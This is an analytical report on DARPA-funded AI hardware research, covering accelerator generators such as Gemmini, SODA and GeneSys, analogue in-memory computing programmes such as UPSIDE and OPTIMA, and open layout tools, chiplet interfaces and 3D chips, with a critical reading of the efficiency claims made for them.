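RTML also partly funded Gemmini, a generator from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is designed to account for the rest of the system around an accelerator. Genc, Kim and colleagues (2019) argue in *Gemmini* that designers usually test accelerators in isolation, although a real one shares memory with a CPU and depends on an operating system. They cite industry studies in which machine-learning systems spent as much as 77% of their time on the CPU even though an accelerator was available.

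Gemmini generates a complete chip with one or more CPUs that can run Linux. The team simulated it on FPGAs, clock cycle by clock cycle. At 1 GHz, a version with a 16-by-16 array classified 22.8 images a second with ResNet-50, 2,670 times as many as its small CPU could alone and 1,130 times as many as a more powerful CPU could. On MobileNetV2, which reuses each number less often, it was only 127 times as fast as the small CPU. These are gains in speed over a very modest processor, so they cannot be compared with DARPA's claim of 1000-fold gains in energy efficiency.

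At 22.8 images a second, Gemmini's array achieves 37% of its theoretical peak. The GeneSys array of the same size reached 59% in the faster of its two versions. The GeneSys simulation used 4-bit numbers and did not run Linux, so the difference is weak evidence of which array is better. In Gemmini's layout, the array takes up 11% of the area and on-chip memory 67%.

Genc and colleagues report that Gemmini designs have also been manufactured as chips, in TSMC's 16-nanometre process and Intel's 22-nanometre process. They do not give the measured power of either chip or say whether RTML paid for the manufacturing.

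A third generator, SODA, comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the Politecnico di Milano. *SODA Synthesizer* (Bohm Agostini, Curzel and colleagues, 2022) lists RTML as a funder, through a project called SODALITE, along with the Department of Energy and the laboratory.

Most of VeriGOOD-ML and all of Gemmini start from a circuit template. SODA instead builds a circuit from the program. Its first stage rewrites the program's loops. This stage can split a large loop into blocks that fit in a small memory, run several rounds of a loop at once, and keep a number in a register instead of reading it from memory again. A technique called high-level synthesis then assigns each calculation to a clock tick and a piece of hardware.

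The SODA team demonstrated this on 14 standard linear algebra routines and on LeNet, a 1998 network that recognises handwritten digits and is tiny compared with ResNet-50. SODA produced a circuit for each routine, and the loop changes made most of these circuits considerably faster. For LeNet, the faster circuits were also larger. Synthesis from a program can handle an operation for which nobody has designed a template, but it cannot rely on years of human work on one arrangement, such as a systolic array.

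*Towards Automatic and Agile AI/ML Accelerator Design with End-to-End Synthesis* (Zhang, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2021) describes a search program that tries different versions of a SODA design and uses the results to choose which to try next. SODA can pass its Verilog either to commercial layout software or to the free OpenROAD tools, so in principle a researcher could go from a neural network to a layout without paying for a licence.

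### GeneSys after the first layouts

In 2021 the VeriGOOD-ML team was preparing a chip with a GeneSys engine, a shared on-chip memory and some analogue circuits that another automatic tool had laid out. The San Diego laboratory has since taped out a GeneSys design, but the group's later energy figures still came from software.

*Tandem Processor* (Ghodrati, Kinzer and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the part of GeneSys that handles everything except matrix multiplication. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, uses three types of these other operations, while language models such as BERT and GPT-2 use ten. They make up a small part of the arithmetic but, as Amdahl's law predicts, take up a larger share of the running time as systolic arrays get faster. The team designed a programmable processor that works alongside the array to handle them.

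Over seven networks, the new version of GeneSys was on average 48 times as fast as Gemmini with one CPU core, and 5.9 times as fast as a hypothetical Gemmini with 32 cores. On VGG-16, it was slightly slower than Gemmini. Most of GeneSys's advantage came from operations that Gemmini's array could not perform, which its single core had to process one number at a time. On BERT, for example, the core accounted for nearly all of Gemmini's running time.

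The designers of one of the two systems made this comparison, although they made some allowances for the other by leaving out the delays that Linux would cause and assuming that 32 cores would be 32 times as fast as one. The result does support Genc and colleagues' warning about testing accelerators in isolation, because two arrays with similar peak speeds can differ enormously on a whole network.

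The energy results are weaker. Ghodrati and colleagues calculated the new processor's power from synthesis in a 15-nanometre process, with a separate model for memory, and took the energy of the matrix array from other researchers' reports. In the same year, several of the same people showed how unreliable power estimates from synthesis alone can be. The claimed energy saving of 1.4 times over a TPU-like design is small enough for such errors to matter. The saving of 39 times over a system that sends the extra operations to a desktop CPU is much more reliable, because that CPU is rated at 165 watts and the new processor at 2.7.

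### Automatic design in 2025 and 2026

Anyone can now use parts of what RTML planned. The project's website, GeneSys, offers a compiler that accepts PyTorch or TensorFlow models, a hardware generator, and tests that include BERT and GPT-2. Users can try a design on rented FPGAs in Amazon's cloud before paying for a chip. The site advertises "minimal human intervention", which is more cautious than VeriGOOD-ML's "no human in the loop".

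SODA is also still in use. In *SODA Synthesizer*, Bohm Agostini, Castellana and colleagues presented it at a conference in February 2026 as a tool for putting AI models on FPGAs. FPGAs can be reconfigured, so they are a reasonable response to the problem that *Bridging Python to Silicon* (2022) described, that algorithms change too quickly for people to design circuits by hand. Researchers at the laboratory have also begun using machine learning to choose the loop changes for each type of network layer.

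Going from an idea to a tape-out has also become faster. Revina, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Taping Out Three Class Chips Per Semester in Intel 16 Technology* that Berkeley students can design a chip and send it to Intel for manufacturing within a 15-week course. The students are beginners and use Chipyard, the open-source framework that Gemmini fits into. The 15 weeks cover both circuit design and layout, and manufacturing and testing come afterwards.

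Engineers can now also ask a language model to write Verilog from a description in English. This gives them more freedom than a template, since the model can attempt any circuit that somebody can describe, but the result is harder to check. The parts of a systolic array generator have been through many tests, and most of that work stays valid when the array changes from 32 to 64 rows, whereas newly written code has to be tested from scratch. A circuit can pass a set of tests and still fail on a rare combination of inputs, and those tests don't measure how much power it will use. Language models could therefore make the first draft of a chip much cheaper without reducing the cost of verification and layout as much.

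DARPA soon looked beyond single accelerators. Leef (2021) presented an industry group with a list of the agency's design-tool programmes that included RTML-Plus, an extension for complete chips that run several tasks in parallel.

### What a simulated layout can miss

A layout gives a good estimate of a chip's area because the software has to place every gate and wire. The power estimate is less certain because power also depends on the data being processed. The VeriGOOD-ML simulator counts operations and memory accesses and assigns a fixed energy to each, on the assumption that the input data makes little difference. Processing an image with large dark areas, which produces many zeros, might take less energy than the simulator predicts.

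Manufacturing differences make transistors with the same design leak different amounts of current, which no single layout can show. Transistors also leak more as they get hotter. Harvard's *Chip Gallery*, a page on the university's prototype chips, says chips are worth building partly because measurements reveal power and variability problems "in ways that simulations alone cannot provide".

Genc and colleagues found two other faults by running Linux on a simulated Gemmini chip. The system could freeze if the operating system switched between programs at the wrong moment, and the accelerator sometimes read memory it had no permission to use. Simpler tests had missed both. A simulation of the accelerator alone, like the one that produced the ResNet-50 figures for GeneSys, could not have caught them.

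A finished chip can fall well short of its simulated performance. *Speeding Towards Silicon* (2024) describes a convolution accelerator that four Berkeley students designed in the tape-out course. In simulation, it ran convolutions 150 times as fast as the ordinary processor on the same chip, but on the finished chip it was only 65 times as fast. This is one chip by beginners, and the comparison is of speed, not energy use, but a similar loss would reduce the 0.93 TOPS/W of the largest GeneSys design to about 0.4.

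## What laboratory chips have measured

DARPA's largest efficiency claim, made on its AI Next page, is that it "demonstrated analog processing of AI algorithms with 1000x speedup and 1000x power efficiency" compared with state-of-the-art digital processors. DARPA does not name the analogue chip, the task or the digital processors, and it cites no publication.

The power efficiency figure can also mean different things. If it refers to operations per joule, a chip that is 1000 times as fast and 1000 times as efficient draws the same power as the one it replaces. If it means the chip draws a thousandth of the power while running 1000 times as fast, each operation takes a millionth of the energy.

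### UPSIDE, the likeliest origin

The closest match is an earlier programme, Unconventional Processing of Signals for Intelligent Data Exploitation (UPSIDE), which DARPA opened in August 2012. It aimed to analyse surveillance video using very little power. DARPA's *Digital processors limited by power; what's the upside?* (2012) sets out three tasks. Teams had to develop a computing method and an image-processing application to test it on, then build the method in mixed-signal CMOS (the standard chip technology, with analogue and digital circuits together), and build it again with new nanoscale devices.

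Hammerstrom, in *UPSIDE / Cortical Processor Study*, a set of slides from about 2015, shows how such a device could find the edges in an image. Dan Hammerstrom managed the programme at the time. The method uses oscillators, which are circuits that swing back and forth at a steady rate:

1. The chip takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and sets a group of connected oscillators according to the pixel values.
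2. The oscillators influence one another until they settle into their state of lowest energy.
3. The chip compares that energy with a stored value for each possible feature and picks the closest match.
4. It moves on to the next patch.

The oscillators do most of the computation by settling into a steady state, whereas a digital processor would multiply and add dozens of numbers to get the same answer.

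According to GovLoop's *DARPA’s UPSIDE Seeks to Rethink Computing*, DARPA planned to judge proposals on speed, power efficiency and accuracy, and to reject any that offered only evolutionary improvements. The table compares the programme's goals with later claims, one of which comes from an abstract on the website of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, in which UPSIDE's founding manager described the programme.

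| Source | Gain in speed | Gain in power efficiency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPSIDE solicitation, from GovLoop | 1000 | 10,000 | Goal |
| Slides by Hammerstrom | 100 | 1000 | Unclear whether measured |
| Abstract at EPFL | 100 | 1000 | "Are demonstrating" |
| AI Next page, DARPA | 1000 | 1000 | "Has demonstrated" |

The last three rows show the same gain in power efficiency, and all three concern analogue circuits. UPSIDE is therefore a plausible origin of the AI Next claim, but this is inferred from similar numbers. The speed gain on the AI Next page is ten times what Hammerstrom reported and equals UPSIDE's original goal. The page's writer may have combined a goal with a result, or may have had a different project in mind. Checking the claim would require a named chip and task.

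Hammerstrom's own figures are also hard to check. They appear on a slide about processing images from ARGUS-IS, an airborne surveillance camera, at "40GP/s" (presumably 40 billion pixels a second) on 5 watts, or 125 picojoules per pixel. Another slide gives the aim as cutting the power for such processing from kilowatts to watts, which suggests that the comparison was with general-purpose processors.

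If so, part of the gain came from specialisation and didn't require analogue circuits. By the 45-nanometre figures given earlier, 125 picojoules is enough for the arithmetic in about 500 8-bit MACs. A custom digital chip would also need energy for memory and control, but it might still have achieved much of the saving. Measuring the benefit of analogue computing requires a comparison with a digital chip designed for the same task.

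UPSIDE also covered only the front end of image analysis, which includes filtering an image and finding its features. DARPA was studying the back end, which works out what is happening in the scene, in a separate effort, the Cortical Processor study. Even a 1000-fold gain at the front end would not reduce the energy the back end uses.

### A measured chip with a custom baseline

One UPSIDE result has a custom digital baseline. The University of Tennessee's team built an analogue chip of 0.9 by 0.4 millimetres in a 130-nanometre process. The chip learns to recognise patterns and stores what it has learned as electric charge on floating gates, the insulated pieces of conductor that hold data in flash memory. Its seven processing nodes, arranged in three layers, reduce each input to a short list of features, which a separate neural network then classifies.

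Hammerstrom reports 480 billion operations per joule during training, 282 times the 1.7 billion for an equivalent custom digital design. Accuracy was comparable to software's in a test that corrupted up to half of each pattern.

The size of the analogue chip's lead depends heavily on how efficient the digital design was. The slides describe that design only as "synthesized", so it was probably never manufactured, and the VeriGOOD-ML team found that power estimates made straight after synthesis can be badly wrong. The digital design is listed at 1.7 billion operations per joule, or 588 picojoules per operation. A 32-bit floating-point operation took at most 3.7 picojoules at 45 nanometres, and under ideal scaling it would have taken about 90 at 130 nanometres. If the digital design used the same process as the analogue chip, it must have spent most of its energy on something other than arithmetic,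 unless the slides count larger steps as single operations.

In absolute terms, the chip achieved 0.48 TOPS/W, far below RTML's target of 10 TOPS/W despite the 282-fold improvement. The largest GeneSys design in the previous section, which is fully digital, delivered 0.93 TOPS/W in simulation. The two did different tasks, and GeneSys benefited from a 12-nanometre process, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach is better. The title of a journal article about the Tennessee chip claims 1 TOPS/W, about twice the figure for training.

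UPSIDE's nanoscale devices were further from practical use. One group worked on spin-torque oscillators, magnetic devices that oscillate when a current passes through them. Simulations had predicted 45 microwatts per oscillator, but the team measured 100. The slides give a projected 10 microwatts for a later version that would run on a tenth of the current. Another group built a 12-by-12 grid of memristors and used it to sort black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels into four classes. There are only 512 such images, so a digital chip could look up the class of each one in a 128-byte table.

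New devices have had trouble competing with ordinary CMOS transistors ever since. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artificial intelligence (AI) pushes military to next-gen computer performance with energy efficiency* reports on DARPA's Fast and Curious programme. In February 2026 the agency was still looking for logic devices 100 to 1000 times as efficient as CMOS. No single alternative had yet matched CMOS in all of speed, energy use, scalability and density.

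### Flash cells and memristors

Flash memory is a more conventional way to store analogue weights because factories already mass-produce it. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which belonged to the UPSIDE team led by the defence company BAE Systems, adapted a commercial flash design. In *Redesigning Commercial Floating-Gate Memory for Analog Computing Applications*, Merrikh Bayat, Guo and colleagues (2014) changed the layout so that they could tune each cell separately. They could set a cell's current to within about 1% of any value in a range of almost 1000 to 1.

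The new cells took up about twice the area of the original cells, but at most a tenth of the area of cells in other analogue circuits. Hammerstrom's slides give a density advantage of more than 500 times for what appears to be the same technology. Both figures could be correct if they use different baselines, but the slides do not identify their baseline.

The Santa Barbara group then used such cells to build a multiplier, which multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of weights. *Temperature-Insensitive Analog Vector-by-Matrix Multiplier Based on 55 nm NOR Flash Memory Cells* (2016) reports errors of a few percent and drift of similar size as the temperature changes. The researchers estimated that the multiplier's speed and energy efficiency were several orders of magnitude better than those of digital multipliers with similar precision. They based this estimate on measurements of the cells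 and had "not yet directly measured" the multiplier's speed or energy efficiency.

An error of 3% of the full range leaves about 33 distinguishable steps, or roughly 5 bits. The energy of a digital multiplier grows roughly as the square of the number of bits, so a 5-bit multiplier needs only about a tenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Comparing an analogue array with 16-bit digital arithmetic, instead of digital arithmetic of similar precision, would therefore exaggerate the array's advantage about tenfold.

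Memristors may be able to hold more data in less space than flash. FRANC was DARPA's main programme for this kind of new memory, but the agency also funded memristor research at the University of Massachusetts Amherst through its Young Faculty Award. DARPA's *Memristive Crossbar Arrays for Brain-Inspired Computing*, a summary by Qiangfei Xia and J. Joshua Yang, describes memristors built on top of transistors from a commercial foundry. Each memristor has its own transistor, so the researchers can adjust one cell without disturbing its neighbours.

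| Property | Reported value | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Working cells | 99.8% | About 16 faulty cells in an array of 128 by 64 |
| Stable levels per cell | More than 64 | At least 6 bits |
| Endurance | 120 billion cycles | Almost four years at 1000 changes a second |

Xia and Yang used physical arrays of this kind to compress images, train a neural network directly on the hardware, and run reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and a recurrent network. Training on the array is particularly relevant to machines that have to learn in the field. Xia and Yang claim improvements of "orders of magnitude" in speed and energy efficiency, but their summary includes no efficiency measurements.

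A 128-by-64 array has 8,192 cells. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so storing them with two cells per weight would take 6,250 such arrays, plus the converters and wiring that connect them. A working laboratory array shows that the devices can compute and that researchers can make some good samples, but not whether thousands of arrays from a production line would behave alike or how much power the circuits between them would draw.

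### Capacitors and OPTIMA

The currents in flash cells and memristors vary with temperature and with small differences in the material. In 2017 Naveen Verma's group at Princeton avoided this by representing the answer as charge on capacitors. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s OPTIMA program seeks ultra-efficient AI chips*, Verma describes each capacitor as "a metal wire, sitting next to a metal wire". Its capacitance depends on the distance between the wires, which chip factories control very precisely.

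In the simplest kind of switched-capacitor array, inputs and weights are single bits. A cell charges its capacitor if both its input and its weight are 1, and leaves it empty otherwise. The chip then connects all the capacitors in a column so that the charge spreads evenly among them. If five of eight equal capacitors start at 0.8 volts and the other three are empty, the column settles at 0.5 volts, which a converter reads as 5.

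A column of 256 cells gives a whole number from 0 to 256, which an 8-bit converter can read almost exactly. The 4-bit products in the earlier example needed 16 bits. But multiplying 4-bit numbers one bit at a time takes 16 conversions, one for each combination of an input bit and a weight bit, and a digital circuit then has to add up the results.

Verma and colleagues founded EnCharge AI in 2022 to sell chips based on this work. Princeton has made several generations of these chips. In what reads as a company announcement, Defense and Munitions reports an "order-of-magnitude" improvement in computing efficiency over digital accelerators, but does not identify the accelerators or the network, or give the accuracy. Verma told Breaking Defense that analogue computing can be a hundred times as efficient as digital. The improvement claimed for finished chips is about a tenth of that, and about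 a hundredth of the figure on the AI Next page.

DARPA extended this research with Optimum Processing Technology Inside Memory Arrays (OPTIMA). The programme began in December 2023 and could cost up to $78 million over four and a half years. Princeton, with EnCharge as a subcontractor, could receive about $18.5 million, Georgia Tech $9.1 million and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) $8 million. IBM and the German chip maker Infineon also have contracts but did not disclose the amounts.

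UCLA stores data in transistors by changing their threshold voltage, the voltage at which they turn on. Sudhakar Pamarti, who leads the work, says this stores data more than 50 times as compactly as other approaches. Georgia Tech also builds its multiply-accumulate circuits from transistors. Its team has tested devices at temperatures from cryogenic to 85°C and under five megarads of gamma radiation, which is five times what current radiation-hardened chips can survive, according to Breaking Defense. These tests are useful evidence for drones and spacecraft, but they covered individual devices and did not measure how accurately a full neural network would run in the same conditions.

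Military & Aerospace Electronics lists OPTIMA's targets. The endurance figures below assume that the printed "1,010" and "1,011" are misprints for powers of ten.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What teams build | Multiplying element | Better multiplying element | Complete accelerator |
| Energy | 1 femtojoule per bit | 0.5 femtojoules per bit | 300 TOPS/W |
| Speed | 5 nanoseconds per read | 1 nanosecond per read | 100 TOPS |
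| Read endurance | 10 billion | 100 billion | Not listed |

At the new target of 300 TOPS/W, a MAC takes 6.7 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), and an accelerator running at 100 TOPS would draw a third of a watt. The new target is 30 times RTML's 2019 target of 10 TOPS/W.

The endurance target of 100 billion reads is too low for some networks. At one read every nanosecond, a cell would reach it in 100 seconds. A language model that produces 20 tokens a second for one user reads each weight about 20 times a second, so its cells would last more than 150 years. But ResNet-50 applies each weight in its first layer at 12,544 positions in every image. At 30 images a second, with one read per position, those cells would reach the limit in about three days. DARPA may have meant the figure as a minimum for testing, and a designer could spread the reads over several copies of the most frequently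 read weights, but a test of efficiency alone would not show how soon the cells reach their limit.

By March 2024, EnCharge was closer to a product than the other university teams. Verma said the company had built many chips and was supplying them to customers. It was also writing software to make the chips work with existing AI programs, which isn't needed to measure an array in a laboratory.

### Computing inside the image sensor

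A camera can save energy by sending less data to its processor. In 2021 DARPA began the In-Pixel Intelligent Processing (IP2) programme, which puts the first steps of a neural network into the sensor. It aimed to reduce the data stream at least tenfold, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA eyes artificial intelligence (AI) to embedded computing in high-end video processing* (2021).

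SRI, a research institute in California, designed a sensor with a tiny processor around every group of four pixels. The system uses the previous frame to predict which parts of the next one will matter, and the sensor sends only those parts to a chip behind it. A self-driving car's camera could leave out the sky and the car's own bonnet, for example. When the system can predict an object's path with high confidence, it can also skip that object for some frames and use the time to process unfamiliar parts of the scene.

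SRI reports a tenfold reduction in bandwidth and more than tenfold improvements in power and speed. These figures come from simulations, like those for the layouts in the previous section, and not from measured chips. SRI does not identify the baseline or what the power figure includes. The saving must also depend on the scene. If nine tenths of the pixels are irrelevant, the sensor can send a tenth of the data. But when a drone turns sharply, most of the picture is new, and the previous frame is a poor guide to what matters.

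### From an array to a complete system

Many of the largest gains apply to small pieces of hardware. A hypothetical camera illustrates how these gains change when the comparison includes more of the equipment. The camera runs ResNet-50 on 30 images a second, with 4-bit weights and 8.2 billion operations per image. It uses either a digital chip that achieves RTML's 10 TOPS/W or an analogue chip that achieves OPTIMA's 300 TOPS/W.

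OPTIMA's Phase 2 element uses 0.5 femtojoules per bit. If each bit of a weight uses that energy once, a 4-bit multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) takes 2 femtojoules, and the bare array achieves 1000 TOPS/W. If the analogue chip is too small to store all the weights, they come from low-power external memory at 7.4 picojoules per bit. The image sensor and host computer together draw half a watt. The table gives millijoules per image.

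| What the comparison counts | Digital | Analogue, weights fetched | Advantage | Analogue, weights stored | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare analogue array against whole digital chip | 0.82 | 0.008 | 100 | 0.008 | 100 |
| Both whole chips | 0.82 | 0.027 | 30 | 0.027 | 30 |
| Chips and external memory | 1.58 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.027 | 58 |
| Complete camera | 18.2 | 17.5 | 1.05 | 16.7 | 1.09 |

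The analogue array has an initial 100-fold advantage, but it cuts the camera's energy use by less than a tenth. The result in the third row depends on whether the weights fit on the chip. If they do, in-memory computing doesn't have to fetch them, and its advantage grows. But a digital chip with enough SRAM could also store the weights locally, and the advantage would then return to 30-fold.

If the host drew 5 milliwatts instead of 500, the complete analogue system with stored weights would be about nine times as efficient as the digital one. Analogue chips therefore make the most difference in equipment with little else to power, such as a sensor that listens for one sound. Improving other parts also helps, and a more efficient power converter saves energy in every part of the system it supplies. FRANC's awards included $3.1 million for the company Ferric, which Lewis (2018) lists as working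 on magnetic devices for such converters.

DARPA's SDH and DSSoC teams set out to run many programs on one reconfigurable digital chip, so a high figure on a single program would not show that they had succeeded. R&D World described an Arizona State University project, led by Daniel Bliss, to make several types of processor work together on signal processing while remaining easy to use. A fair test would run a mixture of programs and include the energy used by the scheduler, by idle processors and by moving data between processors. It would also record how long programmers needed to get good results.

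### The dispute over analogue computing

Supporters of analogue computing point to how much arithmetic a network of resistors can do without logic circuits. ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, mentions projected efficiency gains of more than 1000 times for such hardware, but notes that its precision is limited.

Verma's main argument is about density. He explains in Electronics Online's *Advanced microchips developed for modern AI workloads* that an in-memory circuit must be efficient and also compact enough to fit inside a very small memory cell. A capacitor made from wires above the cell takes up much less room than a digital multiplier and adder.

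Light and sound reach a device's sensors as analogue signals. An ordinary system converts all of these signals to numbers, then discards most of the data. Murmann (2025), in *Mixed-Signal Interfaces and Compute Fabrics for tinyML Systems*, recommends extracting the useful features while the signal is still analogue, which leaves less data to convert and process.

The main objection to analogue circuits is that they are imprecise. Verma agrees that they have historically been noisy, unreliable and hard to scale up, but says that capacitors solve the problem. Capacitors do remove one large source of error, and processing one bit at a time limits the damage from the rest. Neural networks can also tolerate some imprecision, especially if they are trained with simulated noise. But tolerance varies between networks, and a test on small images cannot show how rare errors across billions of operations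 will affect a large language model.

Critics also point to the energy used for conversion, which was more than half the total in the simulated *MF-Net* array. Designers can reduce it by letting charge build up on a capacitor over several steps and converting only the total, but, as with longer columns, the larger total needs a more precise converter or some rounding. The best balance depends on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, so an efficiency figure is hard to interpret without an accuracy figure.

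Drift matters most where a chip stores its weights as analogue values. The Santa Barbara multiplier drifted by a few percent even though it was designed to resist changes in temperature. Switched-capacitor chips can store their weights as ordinary bits and use analogue signals only for the sum. The bits do not drift in this way, but the chips lose some density because a one-bit cell holds much less than a memristor with 64 levels.

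Writing analogue weights takes time as well. UCLA's team changes a transistor slightly, checks the result and repeats until the value is right. Pamarti acknowledges that this is slow but says most applications need it only once. If each weight took a millisecond and the chip set them one at a time, ten million weights would take almost three hours. Writing them in parallel would be faster. The delay is acceptable for a camera with a fixed network but would be a serious obstacle for a machine that learns in the field, because its weights must change repeatedly.

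Murmann expects significant progress in custom chips for small devices as applications emerge, but warns that applications and machine-learning designs are "in constant flux". Engineers can replace the network on an analogue array with any other that consists mainly of large weighted sums, provided that the weights fit and the precision is high enough. Steps other than weighted sums, which can take up much of a language model's running time, still need digital circuits.

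## What passed into use and what DARPA funded next

OpenROAD, an open-source program that lays out chips, is probably ERI's most widely used product. The University of California San Diego led its development under IDEA, DARPA's programme for automatic layout, from June 2018 until the end of 2023. UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success* puts DARPA's contribution at $17.2 million. The original team also included five other universities, Qualcomm and Arm.

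OpenROAD starts from a network of logic gates, which a separate open-source tool, Yosys, usually produces from Verilog. It draws the floorplan, places the gates, builds the branching wires that carry the clock signal, routes the other connections and writes a GDSII file. A licence for commercial chip-design software can cost $1 million a year, and at that price DARPA's whole contribution would have bought 17 one-year licences.

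OpenROAD has been used for more than 600 tape-outs, according to the project's website. UC San Diego attributes 500 tape-outs to customers of one prototyping company, Efabless, so most of the 600 were probably prototypes, student projects or small production runs. In a lecture, the project's leader, Kahng (2026), said that engineers have used OpenROAD for full layouts in processes down to 12 nanometres, but only for estimates in newer ones. Companies make leading data-centre chips in those newer processes.

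### What free layout costs in power

Two groups have each run their circuits through both open and commercial tools. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) covers two blocks of a chip for particle-physics experiments in a 130-nanometre process. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (Jiang, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) covers three standard test circuits in two smaller processes. All the power figures are software estimates, in milliwatts.

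| Circuit | Process | Commercial tools | Open tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control circuit | 130 nm | 2.00 | 4.37 | 2.2 |
| Noise filter | 130 nm | 4.74 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Encryption | 45 nm | 21.6 | 48.9 | 2.3 |
| Small processor | 45 nm | 12.1 | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Image encoder | 45 nm | 78.4 | 143.6 | 1.8 |
| Encryption | 7 nm | 6.6 | 30.9 | 4.7 |
| Small processor | 7 nm | 5.2 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
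| Image encoder | 7 nm | 24.7 | 46.4 | 1.9 |

IDEA's budget documents apparently set a target of layouts half as good as the best traditional ones. Six of the eight circuits come close to that target on power. In the worst case, a specialised circuit that would be ten times as efficient as a GPU if designed with commercial tools would be only about twice as efficient. Jiang and colleagues included the commercial results for context and warn against using them to rank the tools.

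Their most useful experiment mixed the two sets of tools on the encryption circuit, in a 45-nanometre version split over two stacked chips. The circuit used 20.3 milliwatts when designed with commercial tools alone and 46.3 with open tools alone. It used 24.6 with commercial software for synthesis and OpenROAD for the rest, and 38.8 with Yosys for synthesis and commercial software for the rest. Most of the extra power therefore came from using Yosys, which is not part of OpenROAD. If a design team already has a licence for commercial synthesis, using OpenROAD for layout might increase a circuit's power use by only about a fifth, although this estimate comes from a single circuit.

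*Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real silicon. The team used only open tools to design a 34-square-millimetre processor that can run Linux. Made in a 130-nanometre process, it ran at 62 MHz at its normal voltage. Placement and routing took 24 hours of computing and synthesis about two more, close to IDEA's 24-hour goal. But the team first improved Yosys, adjusted OpenROAD's settings and added small obstacles to steer the wiring away from crowded areas, so the chip was not designed with "no human in the loop". Its best efficiency was 18.9 million 64-bit operations per joule, or 53 nanojoules each, which is unremarkable for a general-purpose processor in such an old process. The test does not show how well the tools would handle an accelerator.

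Freitas and colleagues recommend open tools for prototypes and teaching, and commercial ones where limits on power or area are strict. Ascenium, a processor start-up, uses OpenROAD for prototypes. It compares hundreds of versions of a design before it settles on one, which would be expensive with a paid licence for every computer. Its head of engineering told OpenROAD (2025) that a failure in OpenROAD reliably means the design needs work. A tool that makes designs use more power than necessary can still rank them correctly if the excess is about the same proportion for each.

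DARPA's funding ended on 31 December 2023. The company Precision Innovations now maintains OpenROAD and sells support for it. A non-profit foundation supported by Google oversees the wider project.

### A chiplet interface that industry replaced

CHIPS, DARPA's programme for reusable chiplets, needed a common connection so that one company could use another's parts. Intel, one of the dozen main contractors DARPA (2017) named when the programme began, supplied the Advanced Interface Bus (AIB). AIB sends bits side by side over many short wires, with a clock signal alongside. A conventional high-speed link sends them one after another over a few wires and needs extra circuits to pack and unpack the stream.

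*Heterogeneous Integration Enables Next Generation Systems*, by Intel's Sergey Shumarayev, reports that AIB uses 1 picojoule per bit and a typical conventional link uses 16. Sending a 16-bit number to the next chiplet therefore takes 16 picojoules over AIB instead of 256. Reading a large on-chip SRAM at 45 nanometres takes a similar amount, 11 picojoules, so dividing a design into chiplets need not make it much less efficient. The comparison between links is Intel's and applies to Intel's packaging.

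Several companies built chiplets that connect to Intel's FPGAs through AIB. WikiChip Fuse's *How Ayar Labs Collaboration With GF Produces A Photonics Chiplet* describes a radio chiplet from Jariet and one from Ayar Labs that sends data as light. Ayar Labs had developed its chiplet partly under an earlier DARPA programme, according to DARPA (2020). Intel's slides for a chip conference presented a package made with Texas Instruments that combined radio converters with AI software to identify how a radio signal encodes its data.

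This line of work has reached a military aircraft, but only for a test. *Intel EMIB and First SHIP Product* (2023) describes a radio-processing FPGA from SHIP, a Defense Department programme on chip packaging, and lists AIB among its subjects. According to aviationnews.eu, Lockheed Martin later flew electronic-warfare equipment containing an FPGA of this type on a drone at Yuma Proving Ground. The flight shows that the hardware can work in the air, but not that any military unit uses it, and the equipment was used for radio rather than neural networks.

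Outside defence, a different standard took over, Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), which Intel and nine other companies, including AMD, Arm, Samsung and TSMC, announced in 2022. Intel says in *Industry Leaders Foster Open Ecosystem for Chiplet-Based Design* that it developed UCIe by "building on its work" on AIB, and AnandTech also reports in *Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) Announced* that UCIe borrows from AIB. But Tom's Hardware notes in *New UCIe Chiplet Standard Supported by Intel, AMD, and Arm* that AIB "didn't gain much industry traction" and that the two standards are not inherently compatible. CHIPS contributed to UCIe mainly through what Intel's engineers learned.

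### Carbon nanotubes at SkyWater

The 3DSoC team from MIT, Stanford and SkyWater set out to move a laboratory process into a factory. The engineers build resistive RAM and carbon-nanotube transistors directly on top of a finished layer of silicon circuits. Each resistive RAM cell stores data as a high or low resistance. According to SkyWater, the team's programme was worth $61 million and was the largest award in ERI's first round.

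In July 2019, MIT's Max Shulaker showed an ERI conference a wafer that SkyWater had finished the previous Friday. IEEE Spectrum's *First 3D Nanotube and RRAM ICs Come Out of Foundry* quotes his claim that it was the first monolithic 3D chip any foundry had made. The project's second phase began in 2020. I-Connect007's *SkyWater and MIT Begin Second Phase of DARPA-funded 3DSoC Program* reported that the team had by then demonstrated SRAM and a small processor core in the new technology, and had prepared a design kit so that outside customers could try it.

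Five years later, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania presented a more complete SkyWater chip. According to the conference abstract on Carnegie Mellon's website (2025), SkyWater added the upper layers at no more than 415°C because higher temperatures could damage the circuits underneath. Compared with a flat chip of the same area and latency that uses silicon transistors and resistive memory, the chip reads memory four times as fast and does four times as much computation in a given time.

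3DSoC's target was a more than 50-fold improvement. IEEE Spectrum describes that as an advantage over the chips of 2019, whereas the fourfold gain is over a flat design with the same kind of memory, so the target remains unproven. A gain in throughput also doesn't measure how many joules each operation takes. The universities' announcement claims about a tenfold improvement, but SciTechDaily's *This New 3D Chip Could Shatter the “Memory Wall” Holding Back AI* reports that this rests on simulations as well as tests. The announcement also calls the chip the first monolithic 3D chip from a US foundry, which is hard to reconcile with Shulaker's wafer. The abstract makes the narrower and more believable claim that these are the first foundry-made circuits in which complete 3D memory arrays drive digital logic.

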